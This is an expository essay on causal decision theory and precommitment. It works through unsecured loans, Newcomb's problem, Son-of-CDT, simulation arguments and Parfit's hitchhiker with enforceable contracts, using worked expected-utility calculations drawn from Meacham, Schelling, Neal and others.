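# Whether a causal decision theorist can gain the benefits of precommitment by binding itself, and when threats of retaliation make its promises credible

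## What causal decision theory recommends, and what it is to bind oneself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its acts will lead to. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, given its present beliefs. A causal agent is one that follows this rule at every choice and knows that it will continue to do so. Once the other party to a deal has done their part, keeping a promise brings such an agent no further benefit, so the agent breaks it. Anyone who expects this will refuse to rely on the agent's promise.

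The agent can try to fix this beforehand with a binding act, which is a present act that removes a future option or penalizes it heavily enough that the agent will not take it. The other party can also fix the problem by being ready to punish a refusal.

### The expected utility of an act

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over possible worlds:

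EU(*a*) = Σ cr(*w* : *a*) · u(*w*)

Each world *w* is one complete way things might turn out, and u(*w*) measures how much the agent values it. The term cr(*w* : *a*) is a placeholder for the probability the agent gives to *w* when it considers doing *a*. CDT and its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), differ only in this term of the formula. Under EDT, an agent should choose the act that, if performed, would lead it to expect the best outcome.

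- For EDT, cr(*w* : *a*) is the agent's credence (degree of belief) in *w* conditional on *a*: how likely *w* would be, given the news that the agent does *a*.
- For CDT, it is the agent's credence in *w* *imaged* on *a*. To image on an act, take each world the agent thinks possible and move its probability to the most similar world in which the agent performs the act.

The probabilities depend on the act under both theories, but CDT takes the dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. *Causal decision theories*, an Alignment Forum page, describes the procedure in physical terms. The agent imagines the universe as it will be at the moment of acting, changes only the physical act, and runs the laws of physics forward.

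Suppose an inherited trait inclines people to book eye tests and also causes a serious illness. The illness affects 20 per cent of those who book and 5 per cent of those who do not. The test has no effect on the illness. For a man who cannot tell whether he has the trait, the test has a value of 2 units and the illness a value of −100. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of illness given each choice. Booking scores 0.2 × (−100) + 2 = −18 and not booking scores −5, so EDT recommends not booking. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses his present credence *p* that he is ill, which booking cannot change. Booking scores −100*p* + 2 and not booking scores −100*p*, so CDT recommends booking, whatever *p* is. The two theories disagree for the same reason about Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to a forecast of the agent's choice.

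### A loan without security

The problem with promises arises even without such a predictor. A woman wants to borrow $1,000 for a year to buy stock that she will certainly sell for $1,500. The lender asks for $1,100 back. The loan has no collateral and no court can enforce it, the two will never meet again, and nobody else will learn whether she repaid. Both care only about money.

At the end of the year she holds $1,500, and repaying the lender would leave her with $400. He made the loan a year ago, so nothing she does now can affect whether he made it. Keeping the money leaves her $1,100 better off than repaying, so a causal agent keeps it. (An evidential agent would keep it too, because she already knows that she got the loan and repaying would bring her no better news.) The lender can predict this on the first day, so he refuses to lend. Both end with nothing, whereas a repaid loan would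 have brought her $400 and him $100.

She cannot simply decide on the first day to repay, because CDT ranks the acts open to the agent at the time of choice, and repaying next year is not yet one of them. Today she has to forecast her later choice as a fact about the world, like the price of stock. Meacham gives the similar case of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. Going and staying sober is the best plan she can describe, but it is not an act she can perform when deciding whether to go, so she should stay at home.

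Unlike the alcoholic, who expects to fall short of her decision theory, the borrower expects to follow hers exactly. Meacham gives the ordinary reasons for not wanting one's later self to choose freely: that self may have lost information, may value different things, or may deviate from the rule. None of these applies to the borrower. She ranks $1,500 above $400 and $400 above nothing on both days, but her earlier and later selves disagree about whether she should repay because her conduct can have different effects on each day. On the first day, making repayment certain would cause the lender to lend, and so would be worth $400 to her. A year later, repaying would only cause her to lose $1,100.

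### Strotz and Schelling

Two economists published the basic ideas at almost the same time. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. If he gives this year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4, then in 1956 he counts 1957 as 1.25 times as important as 1958. When 1957 arrives, he counts it as twice as important, so he eats more that year than he had planned. Strotz proved that the consumer will in general still want to follow his earlier plans only if the weights shrink by a constant factor each year, because then the relative importance of two dates never changes.

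According to Strotz, a consumer who foresees the conflict can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self, or he can plan consistently by choosing the best plan among those he will actually follow. A causal agent without a binding act is a consistent planner in this sense. The best plan the borrower would carry out is worth nothing, so she would pay up to the $400 she misses out on for a way to precommit.

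The borrower's problem still differs from that of Strotz's consumer. His priorities change over time, so he would want to restrain himself even if nobody else existed. The borrower would have her problem even if she discounted the future at a constant rate, or not at all, because it comes from how the lender responds to what he expects her to do.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." A negotiator who can retreat will face pressure to do so, but if he visibly makes retreat impossible, the other side must choose between his terms and no deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, from reviews of a game theory book he had not read, and that he then saw it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

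### Extra acts and extra willpower

Meacham distinguishes two senses of "being able to bind oneself." It can mean having additional acts to choose from, each of which leads to the outcome of some plan, or having the willpower to make a plan and then invariably carry it through.

He defines the additional acts precisely. A decision problem consists of the agent's current credences, its utilities and its available acts. A *comprehensive strategy* picks one available act for every decision problem. The agent's possible future is a branching tree with a decision problem at each fork. The *binding closure* of the tree is the larger tree formed by adding, at every fork, one new act for each comprehensive strategy. Each new act takes the agent straight to the end point that following that strategy from that fork would have led to.

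When the lender in the loan example forecasts correctly, the borrower gets nothing in the original tree whether or not she asks for the money. The closure adds two acts. She can bind herself to ask and repay, which is worth $400 because a person who followed that strategy would have received the loan. She can also bind herself to ask and default, which is worth nothing because the lender would have turned such a person away. CDT itself now recommends the first of these acts because of its effects.

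Willpower gives a causal agent no such gain, as Meacham argues. If the agent plans only what its theory would have it do at each later choice, it ends up where it would have without willpower. If it plans something the theory forbids, such as repaying an unsecured loan, it cannot carry out the plan and still follow the theory. This argument depends on what "following the theory" means, not on psychology, so it leaves open whether a rational person could keep to a plan by resolve alone, which is the issue in the toxin puzzle. Meacham also allows that an iron will could be described as an additional act, a decision that leads directly to the plan's outcome. Willpower would then be another binding device, and the question would be whether the agent has it.

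The binding closure is a generous idealisation, because it makes every strategy available at every fork, with no penalty for choosing any of them. Real commitment devices usually fix the response to one contingency and leave the rest open. Meacham represents these with *partially binding acts*, which remove branches from the tree. Adding binding acts also changes the decision problem, so philosophers dispute whether an agent's success with them excuses its failure without them.

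### Forms of binding act

A causal agent that wants to bind itself has roughly four kinds of device to look for.

- It can remove the option. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him up and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The borrower could arrange for her customer to pay the first $1,100 directly to the lender, so that she never has it to keep.
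- It can place a forfeit with a third party. Schelling imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else lose $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The borrower would need to stake more than $1,100, and if she would lose the stake with probability *q* only, more than $1,100 divided by *q*.
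- It can sign an enforceable contract with the other party. Schelling observes that corporations enjoy a "right" to be sued, which sounds like a burden and is in fact the power to make a promise, and so to borrow. The power is worth little to a contractor who has no assets to pay damages.
- It can rewrite its own decision procedure, if it has that kind of access to itself. Son-of-CDT is the procedure that a causal agent would install in this way. Installing it is an act with effects, which CDT can recommend. Afterwards the agent may no longer follow CDT at all, and this is how it escapes Meacham's argument about willpower.

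Forfeits have a weakness that loan contracts lack, which is that the holder can be bought off. The seller of the house can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The holder does better to accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells at that price. Schelling suggests making the holder hard to reach, or betting with so many people that bargaining with all of them is impractical. A lender could also release the borrower from her contract, but he has no reason to.

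The other party must also know about the device in time. According to Schelling, making a commitment that the seller cannot see and understand gives up flexibility needlessly. Strotz thought that people precommit less than one might expect because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

### When a threat is credible

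Now suppose that the borrower has no binding device but the lender can retaliate, that is, harm her or withhold a benefit because she refused to pay. He could spend $200 to wreck her shop, which would cost her $1,300. Once he has made the loan, they are in a two-move game in which she moves first.

| What happens | Borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| She repays | +$400 | +$100 |
| She keeps the money, he does nothing | +$1,500 | −$1,000 |
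| She keeps the money, he wrecks the shop | +$200 | −$1,200 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what the player at the last move will do, then take that as given when they consider the move before. If she has kept the money, retaliating would raise the lender's loss from $1,000 to $1,200, so he does nothing. She foresees this and keeps the money, although she would have repaid it if she had believed his threat. The threat fails because it is not credible. A threat is credible if the threatener will have sufficient reason to carry it out when the time comes, or will have no choice.

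A small change reverses the result. Suppose he spends the $200 on seizing goods that he can resell for $300, while the harm to her stays at $1,300. He will now retaliate, because doing so leaves him at −$900 instead of −$1,000. She will therefore repay, which leaves her with $400 instead of $200, so he can safely lend to her even though she has signed nothing. A credible threat is not enough by itself, though. If the seizure cost her only $900, she would default and finish with $600, which is more than the $400 she would have after repaying.

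A lender whose only recourse is to wreck the borrower's shop is in much the same position as the borrower was. He wants her to be certain that he will wreck it if she doesn't repay, but once she has failed to repay, he would rather not. Schelling saw that someone making such a threat has good reason to bind himself, since he never has to carry it out if it succeeds. He could hand the matter to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat. But the commitment must be conditional on her not repaying, because if he were going to wreck the shop whatever she did, repaying would gain her nothing.

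When does binding itself work for a causal agent, given that it must act early enough to influence what the other party does? And when can another party's retaliation replace binding, so that an agent who never bound itself still honours the offer?

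## Newcomb's problem with a chance to bind before the prediction

Robert Nozick first published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000 and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). On a Friday, a predictor examines the agent and forecasts its choice. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The agent chooses the following Monday. It knows all this, cares only about money, and knows that the predictor correctly forecasts the choices of 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers.

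By Monday nothing the agent does can change what is in the closed box. If its credence that the box is full is *c*, CDT assigns one-boxing a value of $1,000,000*c* and two-boxing a value of $1,000,000*c* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *c* is, so a causal agent takes both boxes.

EDT instead uses the probability that the box is full given each choice:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
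- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that EDT favours one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, while CDT favours two-boxing at any accuracy. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

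The two theories agreed about the unsecured loan because the borrower already knew that she had the money. Here the agent does not know what the predictor did, so its choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

### A contract signed on Thursday

Neal's version of the problem gives people ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. Now suppose a causal agent hears about the boxes on Thursday and can bind itself to one-boxing that day. Binding would cause the predictor to examine someone who is going to one-box, so the agent can expect $990,000. If it stays unbound, it knows it will two-box on Monday, so it can expect only $11,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to be bound.

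These are the same figures that EDT gives for the choice on Monday, but a causal agent can use them on Thursday because signing a contract then causally affects both Friday's forecast and Monday's choice.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) formally models such a contract. It costs $300,000 to sign, and a signer who two-boxes forfeits $2,000. In this model, signing makes the predictor certain to forecast one-boxing. The causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made, then one-boxes and ends up with $700,000. The evidential agent refuses to sign because it will one-box anyway and expects $990,000 without paying.

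They value the causal agent's refusal to sign at $501,000, not $11,000, because in their model the agent initially gives even odds that the box is full. On those odds, the most it would pay for the contract is $499,000. But an agent that understands its own decision theory knows it will two-box, so it has no reason to think the odds are even when a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy is about to examine it. It should value refusal at $11,000.

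The forfeit can be smaller than $2,000, because it only has to exceed the $1,000 that the agent gains on Monday by taking the second box. A forfeit of $1,001 makes one-boxing better by a dollar, whether the closed box is full or empty. The agent could leave $1,001 with a third party on Thursday and collect it after one-boxing. It expects to get the money back in full, and making the deposit raises its expected winnings by $979,000.

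The agent can buy off the holder, as with Schelling's bet on the house. If the agent pays the holder $500 on Monday to cancel the arrangement and then takes both boxes, each gains $500. A predictor who foresees this bargain will leave the closed box empty, so the agent needs a holder who cannot cancel the arrangement.

### When the agent does not know whether it is too late

Suppose that the agent can bind itself for free but doesn't know whether the predictor has already made its forecast. Let *t* be the probability that the forecast is still to come. If it is, binding gains the agent $979,000. If it is not, binding only makes the agent leave $1,000 behind on Monday. Binding is worth it to a causal agent when

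979,000*t* > 1,000(1 − *t*)

which means when *t* is greater than 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1 per cent. A causal agent that is 99.8 per cent sure it has come too late should still bind itself.

The same calculation works for a predictor of any accuracy *R*. Binding in time gains the agent 2,000,000*R* − 1,001,000 dollars, and the threshold for *t* is 1/(2,000*R* − 1,000).

| Accuracy | Bound one-boxer expects | Unbound two-boxer expects | Most it would pay to be bound in time | Chance needed that the forecast is still to come |
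|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | 0.10% |
| 90% | $900,000 | $101,000 | $799,000 | 0.13% |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 | $199,000 | 0.5% |
| 51% | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 | 5% |

The gain disappears when accuracy falls to 50.05 per cent, which is also where EDT stops favouring one-boxing. The threshold is low because the $1,000,000 prize is so much larger than the guaranteed $1,000. It rises quickly if binding is expensive. With the $300,000 fee in Everitt and colleagues' contract, *t* would have to exceed 301,000/980,000, or about 31 per cent.

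Binding early helps only if the forecast also responds to what the agent has done. Neal describes a predictor that could exist today, which sorts people into categories and forecasts whatever most people in the same category have chosen. In one of his examples, set in a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, it might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. If the predictor uses only library records, a contract signed on Thursday would not change its forecast and would cost the agent $1,000 on Monday. So *t* is really the probability that the predictor has yet to gather evidence that the binding act will affect.

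### A prediction made before birth

Meacham considers a predictor that makes its prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence this prediction, so *t* is zero. The agent should refuse a free contract that would bind it to one-boxing, because signing would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing. It takes both boxes and, if the predictor is nearly perfect, almost certainly leaves with $1,000.

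Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory against cases in which it leads agents to disaster through a series of choices, though the agents would have avoided the disaster if they had been able to bind themselves. They argued that such cases show how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, not that the theory is wrong. This defence does not help a causal agent in Meacham's example, because the agent can have every binding device from birth and still miss the million.

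### Son-of-CDT

A contract deals with one predictor, but an agent can prepare for all future predictors at once by installing Son-of-CDT. Arbital's online reference entry *Son of CDT* describes a causal agent that writes the code for a successor it expects to face Newcomb's problem. A causal successor would get only $1,000, so the agent writes a different kind.

Son-of-CDT's behavior depends on what the rewrite can influence. Suppose an agent rewrites itself at noon. If a predictor will examine it after noon, becoming a one-boxer causes that predictor to expect one-boxing, which is worth $979,000. If a predictor examined it before noon, becoming a one-boxer would change nothing in the box and would cost $1,000. The best procedure to install therefore takes one box when the predictor gathered its evidence after noon and both boxes when the evidence is older. If the new procedure cannot find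 out when the predictor gathered its evidence, it should one-box whenever the chance that this happened after noon is more than about 0.1 per cent.

A causal agent would choose the same rewrite even if an earlier predictor had foreseen it. Suppose a predictor examined the agent at eleven and foresaw both that it would rewrite itself at noon and how the new procedure would treat forecasts based on older evidence. The predictor therefore left the box empty. If the agent had been going to install unconditional one-boxing instead, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and the agent would have been richer. But at noon, a causal agent treats the evidence from eleven as fixed and considers only what it can still affect. For the same reason, the rewrite does not protect Son-of-CDT against a blackmailer who copied its source code before noon.

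Two agents that install Son-of-CDT at different times will therefore treat the same predictor differently. If the predictor examined both agents at eleven, an agent that rewrote itself at ten will one-box, while an agent that rewrote itself at noon will two-box. The difference reflects what each agent could influence when it rewrote itself, though it looks odd as a view about what is rational on Monday, when the boxes are the same for both agents.

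Meacham calls a decision rule *self-recommending* if the strategies its followers carry out are among those the rule ranks best. CDT fails this test on Thursday, when it ranks a strategy of one-boxing above the one a causal agent will follow, by $979,000. Under Policy-CDT, an agent follows the plan it would have bound itself to earlier. This rule is an attempt to get the same benefit without any rewriting.

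### Two verdicts and one rule

Causal decision theorists argue that they can consistently pay a fortune on Thursday for a guarantee that they will do on Monday what they consider a mistake, because the causal facts are different on the two days. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes an illustration from James Joyce, who defends CDT. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He warns you that on Friday he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept it.

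The charge of inconsistency fails because the agent, like the borrower, wants the same thing on both days. Signing a contract on Thursday could have led the psychologist to put money into the account, but refusing the bill on Monday cannot put it there. Similarly, it is sensible to buy fire insurance before a fire and pointless to buy it afterwards, and nobody thinks that a person who follows both pieces of advice has changed their mind about insurance.

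Neal reports the philosopher John Pollock's further argument for two-boxing. Suppose the predictor relies on a gene that inclines people towards one choice or the other, and you can take a test to learn which variant you have. Once you know the result, you should take both boxes, whichever variant it is. So you should take both boxes without the test, and you should not pay $500 for it. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replies that learning the result changes the problem. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box before the test but not afterwards, so it can be rational to choose differently. The argument therefore gives a causal theorist a good way to explain two-boxing, but it relies on a step that an evidential theorist already rejects.

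### Why ain'cha rich?

The causal agent still ends up poorer. Against a predictor with 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and both sides accept these figures. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" objection, after a question that Allan Gibbard and William Harper put to the causal theorist. Their own answer was that if a good predictor rewards people it expects to be irrational, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." On this view, the two-boxer did the best it could with the boxes in front of it and never had the chance to take a million.

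Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that the causal theorist's position is consistent. An evidential theorist will also deny that a predictor can reliably reward irrational acts in advance, since they consider an act that reliably goes with such a reward to be the rational one.

Causal theorists have also tried to show that evidential agents can end up poor:

- **Transparent boxes.** Gibbard and Harper let the agent see into both boxes before it chooses. Its choice then tells it nothing new about their contents, so an evidential agent takes both. The predictor expects this, and the agent usually gets $1,000.
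- **Baseball bets.** Frank Arntzenius imagines ten games, each of which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose the bet. If it is going to win, $2 is better than $1, and if it is going to lose, losing $1 is better than losing $2. So an evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox and can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees every time and can expect to win $7.

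Meacham points out that the evidential agent could avoid its loss in both cases by binding itself to one-boxing before it sees the boxes, or to backing the Yankees before it hears the predictor. A causal agent cannot avoid its loss this way if the prediction was made before it was born. Anyone who excuses a theory whenever binding would have prevented the loss must therefore excuse EDT here and still count Newcomb's problem against CDT. Meacham rejects this excuse, so he concludes that the objection favours neither theory. Perhaps it should be disregarded, or perhaps it counts against both.

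Neal adds a case in which two-boxers end up richer than one-boxers. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population, and fills everyone's closed box if most people would one-box. Each person knows that 80 per cent of the population would make the same choice, but not which one. Someone who sees themselves as typical will treat their own choice as evidence of the majority's, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. But everyone's closed box has the same contents, so every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer in the same population. The evidential argument for one-boxing can therefore hold even where one-boxers are never richer than the people around them. In the standard problem they are richer, because the predictor makes a separate forecast for each person.

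Greene argues that the dispute is about what to test. One kind of experiment compares acts while holding the money in the bank account fixed. In it, people who accept the psychologist's bill end up $1,000 better off than if they had refused. A second kind compares decision theories by having an accurate predictor examine people who follow each one. In that experiment, people whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get a million dollars, while those whose theory recommends two-boxing tend to get a thousand. Greene thinks that decision theorists should run the second kind, and that someone who cares about causes can accept its results because the theory a person follows can causally affect how much money they get.

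This argument is strong when the predictor examines people who already follow a theory, but weaker when the prediction was made before they were born. If an experimenter then randomly assigned theories to adults, their boxes would already be full or empty, and the assignment could not change the contents. One-boxing theories would still be correlated with wealth if the predictor had somehow foreseen the assignments, but causal theorists have already explained why such a correlation is no reason to one-box. The remaining disagreement is over whether to judge a theory by how its followers fare or by what they can bring about.

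### An agent that might be the simulation

All of this assumes the agent knows that the predictor has already made its forecast. Neal argues that the agent may not know this if the predictor is accurate enough. He thinks a predictor could be moderately good by sorting people into categories, but that accuracy of around 99.99 per cent would require a detailed simulation of a person's thoughts as they consider the boxes. If such a simulation is conscious, it will have the same experiences as the person, so someone considering the boxes cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation the predictor is running to make its forecast.

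This gives a causal agent an ordinary causal reason to one-box. If it is real, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. At even odds, one-boxing is better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The odds do not have to be even. One-boxing is better as long as the chance of being the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. This is almost the same threshold as for binding under uncertainty about the time, and for the same reason, because an agent inside the simulation is choosing before the predictor has filled the box. The agent needs no contract in this case, since the choice itself may influence the forecast. (Wolfgang Spohn reaches one-boxing by another route, counting the decision as already made before the prediction, an argument closely tied to the toxin puzzle.)

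Neal states the argument's assumptions. The first is functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what a system does rather than what it is made of. If a simulation would have no experiences, anyone who has experiences knows that they are real, and a causal agent should take both boxes. The second is that the simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. A simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice, so a causal agent with that attitude should choose as if it were real and again take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in an agent that can never rule out being the real one, but an agent can follow CDT whatever it cares about.

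The technology is also far beyond anything that exists. Neal notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and he suspects that some people's choices depend on details too fine for any simulation to capture. A computer program would be much easier to copy and run in advance, but he treats that as a different problem and leaves open whether the right choice is the same for a program as for a person.

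If the predictor runs several imperfect simulations, a causal agent may do best to choose at random. Neal works through a case in which the predictor runs three such simulations and follows the majority. The best plan is to one-box with a probability of about 99.983 per cent, which is worth eight cents more than always one-boxing. The gain is trivial, but the result counts against treating the agent and its simulations as a single person who must always make the same choice. Each copy chooses separately, and a causal agent considers what its own choice will cause.

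Neal's argument also changes what a causal agent should do about a forecast made before its birth. Suppose the predictor made the forecast by simulating the agent's whole life up to the choice between the boxes. A thirty-year-old agent facing the boxes may then be inside the simulation. If it is, the real agent has not yet been born and the predictor has not yet filled the real box, so a causal agent should one-box. If the predictor instead used statistics and the parents' genes, the agent knows it is too late to affect the forecast. It should take both boxes, and will probably find the closed one empty.

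## Parfit's hitchhiker with an enforceable contract

The predictor in this case is an ordinary driver who is good at telling when people are lying. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But Parfit cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Both can work out that paying would be worse for him once he is home, so the driver does not believe the promise, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

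*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives a version with higher stakes, in which the traveller is dying and being left behind would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000, which she would have to withdraw from a cash machine in town. He cannot enforce payment, but he detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Suppose also that the trip costs him $200 in fuel and time. If he drives her and she pays, she is $999,000 better off than if he had left her, and he is $800 better off.

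### Why the driver leaves her behind

Backward induction starts with the traveller's choice in town, where she is already safe and paying would only cost her $1,000. As Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, nothing she does there can put her back in the desert, so a causal agent refuses to pay. In the desert she already knows that she will refuse, so when the driver asks whether she will pay, saying yes would be a lie. The driver would detect it and leave without her.

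An evidential agent would refuse too, for the same reason that she would default on the unsecured loan.

If the driver is right about 99 per cent of payers and 99 per cent of refusers, a refuser gets a lift one time in a hundred, so her expected gain is $10,000. A payer's expected gain is 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. While the hitchhiker is still in the desert, becoming a payer is therefore worth $979,010 to her. Being a payer is better as long as the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03 per cent, because each percentage point on her chance of rescue is worth $10,000, or ten times the fare.

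Parfit considers the objection that he could simply decide to keep his promise, since deciding this would get him home. He answers that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. (Whether resolve could ever be enough is the subject of the toxin puzzle.)

### A contract with a penalty

Now suppose the driver carries a contract form. If the traveller signs it, reaches town and does not pay the $1,000, she owes a penalty *P*. Let *q* be the probability that someone actually makes her pay the penalty. In town, honouring the deal costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her *qP* on average, so she pays when

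*q* × *P* > $1,000

With a penalty of $5,000 and a 0.15 chance of enforcement, refusing to pay has an expected cost of $750, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying. She would refuse, and the driver can tell, so the contract doesn't help her. If the chance of enforcement is 0.25, refusing has an expected cost of $1,250, so she would pay. She can now truthfully say so, and he lets her in. With this penalty, she would pay only if the chance of enforcement were above 0.2. If the chance were 0.15, the penalty would have to be more than about $6,667.

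Whether she pays depends on how likely she thinks enforcement is when she reaches town. Suppose that in the desert she sincerely believes the courts enforce a quarter of such contracts, but on arrival a lawyer tells her they actually enforce 15 per cent. She then refuses to pay. A driver who can only detect lies would have believed her promise, because she wasn't lying. To predict whether she will pay, he also needs to know something about the courts.

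CDT recommends that the hitchhiker sign a contract that meets the condition. Signing raises her chance of rescue from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, at a price of $1,000, which she will later have sufficient reason to pay. A larger penalty costs her nothing extra, provided that nobody imposes it by mistake.

### What the contract needs

She has to sign before the driver decides whether to take her. Once she is in town, signing would cost her $1,000 and would not get her a ride, so she would refuse to sign for the same reason she would refuse to pay. A driver who lets her sign on arrival has no more security than one who accepts her word.

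The driver also has to know what the hitchhiker signed. Suppose that before her trip she left a bond with a lawyer in town, under which she forfeits $5,000 if she ever cheats a rescuer. A driver who reads people well will see that she means to pay. A driver who can't read people may leave her there, even though she would have paid him. To persuade him, she needs a document whose terms he can check. If it might contain a clause that limits the penalty to $500, he can't rule out that she will refuse to pay.

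A third party must be able to tell whether she paid. Suppose she would pay in cash without witnesses, and a dishonest driver might claim the penalty even if she paid. If the court would impose the penalty 25 per cent of the time when she has refused and 10 per cent when she has paid, paying reduces her expected penalty by only 0.15 × $5,000 = $750. Paying costs $1,000, so she would refuse, and the driver, predicting this, leaves her in the desert. A bank transfer would solve this problem because it leaves a record.

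Excuses written into the contract can cause the same trouble. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) point out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that when only one party can observe an event, that party may have an incentive to lie about it. If the contract excuses the traveller from paying whenever she urgently needs the money for something else, she will claim such a need once she arrives, whether or not she has one.

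Finally, the enforcer must not settle for less afterwards. Suppose a collection agency in town owns the right to the $5,000 penalty. Going to court would bring it $1,250 on average and cost it $400, so it will accept any offer above $850. The traveller offers $900, which is $100 less than the fare. The driver foresees this and leaves her, even though the contract passes the test of *q* × *P*. The contract works only if the cheapest settlement she can expect to reach is more than $1,000.

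An agency with many similar claims has a reason to turn her down, because other debtors would expect the same discount. Schelling made this point about insurance companies, which can threaten a lawsuit convincingly because they have a reputation to keep up for later accidents. (If the driver has to punish her himself, he also needs a reason to carry out the threat, which is a separate problem.)

### The power to be sued

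The traveller's liability to a lawsuit is purely a disadvantage in town, where it is the only reason she pays the $1,000, but it saves her life in the desert. A diplomat with legal immunity and the same money in the bank could not make the driver an enforceable promise, so he would leave her behind. She would gladly waive her immunity if she could. This is why Schelling counts a corporation's "right" to be sued as an advantage.

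Schelling gives a kidnap victim as an example of someone who lacks this power. The kidnapper would like to let the victim go, and the victim would gladly promise not to inform the police, but no court will enforce such a promise. Schelling suggests that the victim might do something in front of the kidnapper that the kidnapper could use to blackmail the victim, so that each could ruin the other.

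What a court could take from the traveller limits what she can credibly promise to pay. Suppose the fare is $1,000 and she owns $3,000 in all. A penalty above $3,000 deters her no more than one of $3,000, and with a 0.25 chance of enforcement she expects to lose at most $750 by refusing to pay. Since that is less than the fare, the driver leaves her, even though she has enough money to pay him.

Being able to promise more can also leave her worse off. If courts would enforce a fare of any size, a driver could ask for $500,000, and signing would still be better than dying. A legal limit on fares would protect her, if it were high enough to make the trip worthwhile for the driver. Schelling notes that the secret ballot works in a similar way. Because no one can check how a person voted, voters cannot sell their votes, but they are also protected from coercion.

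### Contracts that allow withdrawal

So far the contract has been meant to make refusal unattractive. Sandholm and Lesser, two computer scientists designing contracts for automated negotiation, wanted to let parties withdraw for a known fee. In their terms, a *full commitment contract* specifies what each party must do and the price one pays the other, and neither can back out. A *levelled commitment contract* also sets a fee for each party, and either can cancel the whole arrangement by paying their fee to the other.

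This flexibility can make deals possible that full commitment rules out. In one of their examples, a buyer who needs a job done might find another supplier at any price between $0 and $100, with every price equally likely. The supplier might find other work paying anything between $0 and $110, again with every price equally likely. If they wait, the buyer expects to pay $50 and the supplier expects to earn $55, so no fixed price suits both. Sandholm and Lesser set the price at $52.50, with a withdrawal fee of $30 for the buyer and $20 for the supplier. Each can now pay the fee and take a much better offer. The buyer's expected cost falls to about $46, and the supplier's expected income rises to about $62.

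The traveller might want this kind of flexibility while she waits for the driver to fetch his car. If her fee is $100 and another motorist offers her a free lift, she can pay the fee and still save $900. She should be more careful about his fee, because if it is also $100, he gains by abandoning her for anyone who offers him more than $1,100.

In Sandholm and Lesser's model, a buyer backs out when the price is more than the cost of her best alternative plus the fee for withdrawing, provided she ignores the chance that the supplier will withdraw first. Once the hitchhiker reaches town, her alternative costs nothing, because she has already had the ride. Her promise to pay $1,000 is therefore credible only if the fee is at least $1,000. (At exactly $1,000 she is indifferent, and the model assumes that an indifferent party stays in.) If the fee were $600, she would withdraw and pay $600. The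 driver might accept that, since the trip costs him only $200.

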